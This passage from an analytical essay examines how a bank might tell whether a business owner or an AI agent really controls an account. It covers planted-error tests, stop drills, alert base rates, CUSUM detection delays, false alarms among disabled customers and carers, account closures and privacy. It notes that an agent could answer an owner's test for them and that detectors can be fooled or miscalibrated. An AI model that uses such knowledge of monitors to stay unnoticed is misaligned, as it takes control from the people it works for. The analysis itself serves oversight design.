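Good evidence supports the objection. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. An owner who sent every payment to a checker that good would pass the three-error test 96.6% of the time, more often than the attentive owner who worked alone. The bank also couldn't easily make the errors harder to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. AI models found them so easily that the benchmark was useless, and the researchers then made subtler errors, partly by deleting text. If a payment error were subtle enough for the agent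 to miss, most honest owners would probably miss it too.

A bank could hold the test in person, with the owner's phone and laptop out of reach. This is the surest way to exclude the agent, but it also takes away the spreadsheets and records that a conscientious owner would normally use. It is expensive too, since spending one hour of staff time a year on each of 10,000 business customers would require about six full-time employees. It would also burden owners who live far from a branch or can't travel.

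Short time limits are cheaper but less effective, because an agent can answer in seconds. A limit works only if passing the question to the agent takes longer than answering it unaided, which might be true on a phone call but is unlikely on a screen. Time pressure could also distort the result. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI's first suggestion when they had less time, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, calls the evidence on time limits ambiguous. An owner who reads slowly, has a disability or is serving a customer could fail without having handed any control to an agent.

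A third reply is to test whether the owner can stop the agent, rather than what the owner knows, because knowing the right answer doesn't halt a payment. If the owner could pass by typing "stop" to the agent, the test would show only that the agent obeys, not that the owner could stop it without its cooperation. A stricter drill would require the owner to cancel the agent's access at the bank. But a well-designed bank would let the owner do this with a single button, so an owner who hadn't thought about the shop for a year would also pass.

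A bank might also accept a test of the owner and an AI checker together. If the owner uses a second, independent AI system to check the agent's payments and acts on its warnings, the shop may be better supervised than most. The checks are worth much less if the agent that made the payments also does the checking. Either way, a pass would show that someone or something catches errors, which helps prevent losses but doesn't establish that the human is in control.

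### Does unused power count as control?

Some owners can intervene but choose not to. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets agents run without approval for all of his own coding, often three or four at once, and checks in when he needs to. When an agent reviews colleagues' work on his behalf, he reads each comment himself. A record of approvals would make Kai look absent most of the time, even though he has decided where his attention matters.

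The shop's owner could make a similar choice. Suppose the owner checks all 900 payments the agent makes over three months, which takes 15 hours at a minute each, and finds two mistakes worth $60 in total. The owner then decides to read a weekly summary, look closely at anything above $500 and ignore the rest. If the owner doesn't intervene in the following six months, that may be because nothing went wrong.

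To test the owner fairly, the bank should respect that choice and plant only errors large enough to matter to the owner, such as the order for 2,000 pans. An owner who misses a planted $12 overcharge on postage has not failed at anything they were trying to do.

The harder case is an owner who no longer reads even the summary but could still switch the agent off at any moment. One can reasonably argue that this owner remains in control, because the agent works only while the owner allows it, the ownership rules count even unused power, and nobody says that shareholders have lost a company because they never attend its meetings.

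But the power to stop something makes a difference only if its holder would learn of a reason to use it. Pistillo and colleagues cite work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. When one party prepares all the options, the other tends to approve them. The owner who reads nothing has formal authority but very little real authority.

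Such an owner may also not realise that anything is wrong. In Project Deal, Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker model got worse prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that they still rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 among people with the stronger model.

The sensible test is therefore whether the owner still checks what the agent is doing, not how often they intervene. An owner who reads the summary each week and decides there is no need to stop the agent is still using the power to stop it. An owner who never looks has handed over the account, even if that was a competent decision based on three months of good results. Handing it over may be a good way to run a small shop, and a bank that found out would have no grounds to treat the owner as a suspect.

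Of the four checks, only the stop drill would directly confirm that the owner who never looks still has the power to intervene, and that owner might pass it easily. A planted order for 2,000 pans would come closer to telling the two owners apart, if each handled it without the agent's help.

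## False alarms, rare handovers and time to detection

A test with three planted errors can distinguish an attentive owner from one who barely looks, but a bank with a million accounts can't test every owner every month. It has to choose whom to test using a signal that is easier to collect. If agents have taken over only a few accounts, most of the owners flagged by that signal will still be in control, even if the signal was accurate in laboratory tests.

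### The share of alerts that are right

Three numbers determine this share: the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f.

share right = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the handovers that the method flags. The bottom line adds the human-controlled accounts that it flags by mistake.

Suppose agents have taken over 5,000 of a bank's million accounts, a base rate of 0.5%. A method with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate flags 4,500 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 995,000 accounts, or 9,950, so only 31% of its alerts are correct. The table varies one or two of these numbers at a time.

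| Handovers | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 1% | 5,000 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 4,500 | 4,975 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 83% | 17% | 4,150 | 169,150 | 2.4% |

Halving the false positive rate would greatly increase the share of alerts that are right, while perfect sensitivity would barely change it, because humans control nearly all the accounts. For half the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45% if there were 5,000 handovers and 0.09% if there were 1,000.

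The last row approximates the Ethereum wallet classifier that Niedermayer and colleagues built, which was right 83% of the time when half the wallets were bots. The row assumes 83% for both sensitivity and specificity, the share of human-controlled accounts that are not flagged. If each alert in this row took an hour to review, the bank would need about 100 full-time analysts. The classifier's actual precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 12%, at which about 3% of alerts would be correct. Because the classifier detects software rather than handovers, the share of its alerts that pointed to a real handover would be even lower.

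These figures describe a single check. If the bank repeated the 1% check every month and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 113,000 owners at least once in a year. In practice the errors would fall mostly on the same accounts, since an owner who schedules payments for 4 a.m. does so every month. That would reduce the number of people affected, but the bank would contact some of them repeatedly.

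No bank knows its real base rate, which could also change quickly as more owners adopt agents.

### What a perfect score on 109 sessions proves

The best classifier in FP-Agent, the study of browsing agents, made no errors in testing, but only about 109 test sessions came from humans. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false positives in n independent sessions is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an f of roughly 3/n.

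Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a disaster as proof of safety. The rule gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval and works for more than about 30 cases. For 109 sessions, the upper limit is about 2.7%.

At that rate, the bank with 5,000 handovers would wrongly flag nearly 27,000 owners. Even if it caught every handover, only 16% of its alerts would be right. A system could perform this poorly despite a flawless laboratory score. The researchers would have needed about 300 human sessions without an error to show that the false positive rate was below 1%, and about 3,300 to show that it was below 0.09%.

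The rule also assumes that the sessions are independent, but these came from at most 56 students. If each student's sessions are very similar, the test is more like 56 observations than 109, and the limit rises to about 5%. The true rate for new customers could be even higher, because most of the students had probably supplied training data too. A bank could avoid this overlap by keeping every session from some customers out of the training data and testing only on those customers.

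### Adding up evidence over time

A bank that watches an account for months can let weak evidence accumulate until it is strong enough for an alert. Statisticians call this quickest change detection. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Shewhart's early rule raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. It was slow to detect small changes because it ignored earlier measurements. Page's cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, takes those earlier measurements into account.

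Suppose the kitchenware shop makes a payment before 7 a.m. on 20% of days when the owner decides and on 40% of days when the agent does. Each day, the bank calculates a score:

score = ln (probability of the day's events under the agent ÷ probability under the owner)

A day with an early payment scores ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or +0.69. A day without one scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or −0.29. The bank adds the score to a running total W, which it never lets fall below zero:

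W today = max(0, W yesterday + score today)

The test raises an alert when the running total, W, passes a threshold. While the owner is making the decisions, the average daily score is −0.09, so W keeps returning to zero. After the handover, the average is about +0.1, so W climbs. This average daily increase, D, measures the evidence each day provides, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the bank will accept. Halme and Koivunen show that with a threshold of ln γ, the average time between false alarms on an account is at least γ days. If the bank accepts one false alarm a day across a million accounts, each account can average one every million days, so the threshold is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8.

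delay ≈ ln γ ÷ D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a study of how soon a detector can notice that an AI model has started making things up, explains the formula intuitively. The limit on false alarms sets how many nats of evidence the detector must collect, and each observation supplies D of them. When false alarms have to be very rare, no method can detect the change substantially faster.

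At 0.1 nats of evidence a day, the shop's bank would need about 138 days to detect a takeover, so an agent that took over at the start of month seven would trigger an alert in the middle of month eleven. If the agent paid early on only 26% of days, the evidence would be about 0.01 nats a day and detection would take about 1,380 days, nearly four years.

| False alarms a day across a million accounts | Delay at 0.1 nats a day | Delay at 0.01 nats a day |
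|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 days | 1,380 days |
| 10 | 115 days | 1,150 days |
| 100 | 92 days | 920 days |
| 1,000 | 69 days | 690 days |

Accepting a thousand times as many false alarms only halves the delay. The strength of the evidence affects the delay much more, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also concludes for financial data. The hallucination study estimated that each token, or fragment of text, supplied about 3.5 nats of evidence. With that much evidence from each observation, the bank would need four observations.

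Waiting makes the alerts more reliable. One false alarm a day is 365 a year. If agents took over 5,000 accounts each year and kept them, about 93% of the alerts would eventually be correct, compared with 31% for the single check. But each agent would run its account for four and a half months before the bank noticed.

### When the delay formula is too optimistic

The calculation assumes that the bank knows how the account behaves before and after a handover, that one day's events don't affect the next day's, that the change is sudden and permanent, and that nothing else about the account changes. All of these assumptions could be false for a real shop.

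The bank's biggest problem is that it doesn't know how the agent will behave. If it sets up the scores for an agent that pays early on 40% of days, but the real agent does so on 26%, the average score after the handover is still slightly negative, so the total keeps falling back to zero. By a rough calculation, the average wait for an alert is more than 20 years. Halme and Koivunen warn that methods designed for an exact model can do much worse when the data depart from it even slightly. They describe more robust versions that are slightly slower but more reliable.

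Runs of similar days cause false alarms. An owner might well start early 20 days in a row every December, which would push the total past 13.8. The method would count each morning as independent evidence, although all 20 early starts had the same cause. A permanent change in the owner's habits, such as getting up early with a new baby, would have the same effect on the total as a handover.

The method looks for a sudden change, so it would miss an owner whose attention fades over a year. It would also miss a two-week holiday that leaves the agent in sole charge, because the owner would be back long before the alert.

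Halme and Koivunen also discuss how to limit false alarms across many accounts. A bank could limit the expected share of all alerts that are wrong, called the false discovery rate, instead of limiting false alarms on each account. If the bank had a good estimate of how often handovers happen, it could calculate each account's probability of having had one and raise an alert only above 90%. On average, no more than 10% of the alerts would then be wrong. Without such an estimate, a bank can use methods that work regardless of when handovers happen, but some of these raise the alert threshold over time. A handover in an account's fifth year could then take much longer to detect than one in its first.

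### Combining signals

Suppose the bank adds a second signal, based on payment timing, to the first method. The timing signal flags 60% of handovers and 10% of human-controlled accounts, so it is poor on its own. The table shows the results for 5,000 handovers among a million accounts.

| Rule for an alert | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
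| Either signal, independent errors | 4,800 | About 108,500 | 4% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 2,700 | 995 | 73% |
| Both signals, shared errors | 2,700 | 5,970 | 31% |

Requiring both signals removes nine-tenths of the false alarms if the two signals' mistakes are unrelated. The last row assumes that the mistakes share a cause. For example, many of the owners wrongly flagged by the first signal might use accounting software that also makes their payments look automated, so the second signal flags 60% of them too. It flags real handovers at the same rate, so requiring both signals doesn't raise the share of alerts that are correct, and the bank misses 1,800 more handovers than with the first signal alone.

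The same is true over time. If two independent signals supply 0.1 and 0.05 nats a day, they supply 0.15 together, which cuts the delay from 138 days to 92. If the second signal repeats the first, the delay stays at 138 days.

In FP-Agent, adding browser features restored much of the accuracy that the classifier lost on unfamiliar tasks, which is some evidence that extra signals help. Wang and colleagues explain that browser features don't depend on the task. But the browser features and the original features both detect software, so adding more signals like them could make software detection almost perfect without reducing the bank's false alarms about handovers.

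Errors in a test of the owner are more likely to have different causes from the first signal's errors. If every owner flagged by the first signal took the three-error test, about 99% of those who barely look would fail it, as would about 10% of the attentive ones. The bank would then have roughly 4,470 correct alerts and 1,030 false ones, so 81% would be correct. This assumes that everyone flagged by mistake is attentive and that nobody asks an agent for the answers.

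### Who gets flagged by mistake

An average false positive rate can hide a very high rate in a small group. Suppose 20,000 of the bank's million customers use assistive technology that makes their sessions look automated, and the detector flags half of them. Those 10,000 false alarms would account for the whole 1% rate. The bank could truthfully report that it wrongly flagged only 1% of its human customers, even though nearly all of the people affected were disabled.

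Nobody appears to have measured how often agent detectors flag such users. FP-Agent didn't test any, and its design gives some reason for concern. The second most important feature in the combined classifier was how much the mouse's path curved. A blind customer who uses a screen reader may navigate entirely by keyboard, so there is no path to measure. Wang and colleagues recorded any feature they couldn't calculate as −1. A person who never touches the mouse could therefore have the same values as an agent whose pointer jumps straight to each button.

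Carers can also trigger false alarms. When somebody with power of attorney takes over a relative's account, the bank may see a new device, different typing and different choices all at once. The carer is a human with legal authority, and the bank may have a copy of the document, but that helps only if the monitoring system takes it into account. A phone call to test the account holder's memory of recent payments would be misleading, because the account holder is not supposed to be making the decisions.

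The nearest evidence is about access to accounts. In the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), consumer groups reported that firms had refused accounts to some people with learning disabilities because the firms assumed these applicants needed a power of attorney. The FCA told firms to be careful before concluding that a customer can't manage an account. A bank that tested whether customers were "in control" could easily make the same mistake.

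There also seem to be no published figures on bookkeepers. Banks' application forms often have no obvious place for a charity role such as treasurer, and several charities told the FCA that banks wanted every signatory to come to a branch whenever one changed. A small firm that hired a bookkeeper might not tell its bank, to avoid similar demands, and the bookkeeper's sessions would then look like those of an unknown operator.

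Firms with ordinary automation would probably be the largest group. The Ethereum study's list of bot types, for example, includes programs that make routine payments. A bank that trained a detector on such labels would count a flagged payroll run as a success.

Existing controls also suggest that mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA that they feared banks were more likely to reject applicants with "Muslim-sounding" names, and people in the adult entertainment industry reported that banks had closed their relatives' accounts as well as their own. These are reports from those affected and don't measure error rates. The FCA expects firms that screen applications automatically to check for worse outcomes in particular groups, and a bank would need to make the same check when it uses agent detection.

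### Account closures and appeals

UK banks ended 453,230 customer relationships because of suspected financial crime in 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). That was 11% more than the year before and about ten times the 45,091 reported for 2016/17. The count includes criminal behaviour by customers, such as benefit fraud, and doesn't show how many cases were mistakes. The rise could reflect more crime, better detection or more caution.

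Figures for closures of all kinds are patchy, and the FCA doesn't routinely collect the total. According to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report*, the FCA's 2023 review found that firms in the middle of the range had closed up to 3.4% of personal accounts and 6.9% of business accounts in a year, mostly because of financial crime concerns or because the accounts were dormant. Business customers like the kitchenware shop therefore seem to face a higher risk of closure, though some of the closed accounts were dormant.

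Banks often can't explain afterwards why they closed an account. When the FCA followed up its review, several firms had to correct their stated reasons after checking the files by hand, and many had recorded large numbers of cases as "other". UK Parliament's *Small businesses are facing 'needlessly tougher' circumstances due to actions of banks* reports that banks attributed at least 4,214 business closures to "risk appetite", a term with no consistent definition. A bank that began closing accounts because of suspected agents could easily record those closures as "risk appetite" too, and nobody could then work out how often it had been wrong.

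Appeals provide a partial check. *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco* (Kubiak, 2024) reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received 3,858 complaints about frozen or closed accounts in 2023/24, up nearly 44% in a year. Of these, 705 involved financial crime, money laundering or politically exposed people, compared with 243 three years earlier. *Treasury Committee publishes information from FOS showing increase in debanking complaints* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024) reports that the ombudsman upheld 36% of closure complaints in 2023/24, compared with 27% or less in each of the previous three years.

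The 36% uphold rate doesn't measure the share of closures that were wrong. Few customers complain. There were 705 cases and 408,218 relationships that banks ended for financial crime reasons in the same year, or about one case for every 580 relationships ended. Customers who complain may have stronger cases than most, and the ombudsman may uphold a complaint because the bank handled the closure badly, even if its suspicion was reasonable. The rate is also not unusual. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* gives an average across all products of 34% in 2024/25 and 30% in 2025/26.

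For open-ended contracts made from 28 April 2026, UK banks must give customers 90 days' notice of closure instead of two months, along with a detailed and specific explanation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* says the minimum notice doesn't apply when the bank thinks someone is using the account for crime. An honest shop run by an agent shouldn't fall under that exception. Its bank would have to explain the closure, but the owner would find it hard to challenge an explanation based on a model's score for mouse movements.

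### The privacy cost of watching everyone

A bank can't know in advance whose behaviour will change, so it has to monitor everybody. In the example with 5,000 handovers, it would record the behaviour of 199 owners who were still in charge for every one who wasn't. FP-Agent calculated 468 features for each session. No study appears to have measured how much privacy bank customers lose through this kind of monitoring, but the records would be sensitive. For example, a change in someone's typing might come from an injury or an illness, which the bank has no reason to know about.

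Wang and colleagues told the students what they were collecting, obtained their consent and let them stop at any time. They also scrambled internet addresses and kept the records of who had taken part separate from the behavioural data. A bank would find these protections hard to copy, because it would need to link months of behaviour to a named customer, and a customer who refused might have to bank elsewhere.

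CUSUM could let a bank store less data. Updating the running total requires only yesterday's total and today's score, so the bank could delete each day's keystrokes and mouse movements as soon as it had scored them. But an owner who later disputed an alert would then have no record to check. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the data for a few weeks after an alert and delete it for accounts without one.

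The bank could also monitor fewer people at once. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for observers who can follow only some of their data streams. The observer follows one stream until its total returns to zero, then moves to the next. This would spare most account owners from monitoring on any given day, but a handover could go unnoticed until the bank next monitored that account.

### Choosing a response to an alert

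How much a false alarm matters depends on what the bank does next. If p is the chance that an alert is right, B the harm that a correct response prevents and H the harm that the same response does to an owner who is still in charge, acting makes sense on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

If 31% of alerts are right, responding to every alert does more good than harm only if the harm of a mistaken response is less than 0.45 times the benefit of a correct one. This limit falls to 0.09 times the benefit if 8% of alerts are right, and to 0.025 times if 2.4% are right.

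| Response | What it costs an owner who is still in charge | How easily the bank can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the banking app | A few minutes | Nothing to undo |
| Phone call or planted errors | Perhaps an hour, and some annoyance | Nothing to undo |
| Extra approval for new or large payments | Delays to unusual orders | At once |
| Freeze | Unpaid suppliers and wages, lost sales | Quickly, but the missed payments remain |
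| Closure | Finding another bank, possibly with a financial crime concern on file | With difficulty |

If the bank using the first method sent everyone it flagged a question that took five minutes to answer, the 9,950 owners flagged by mistake would lose a total of about 830 hours. If it froze their accounts for three days, and each account made ten payments a day like the kitchenware shop's, it would delay almost 300,000 legitimate payments. The FCA focused less on suspensions than on closures because a bank can reverse a suspension, but it acknowledged that suspensions can do significant harm and said that firms should investigate within a reasonable time.

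Closing an account can do damage that is hard to foresee. Representatives of the adult entertainment industry told the FCA that people who lost business accounts sometimes had to use personal ones, which revealed their names to clients and exposed them to blackmail.

The bank can save harsher responses for cases with more evidence. It might begin with a question, test the owners whose answers are unclear, and ask those who fail the test to approve each large payment. Even after the three-error test, about 19% of the remaining alerts would be false, so freezing all of those accounts would affect more than 1,000 attentive owners.

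The inequality also depends on B, which may be small for a handover. Stopping a fraud saves somebody's money. If the bank froze the kitchenware shop's account in month eleven, it would be right that an agent was in charge, but the freeze would stop the agent from paying suppliers, which it had been doing on time. A freeze would make sense only if the bank had further evidence of harm, such as payments to a suspected fraudster or losses the owner didn't know about.
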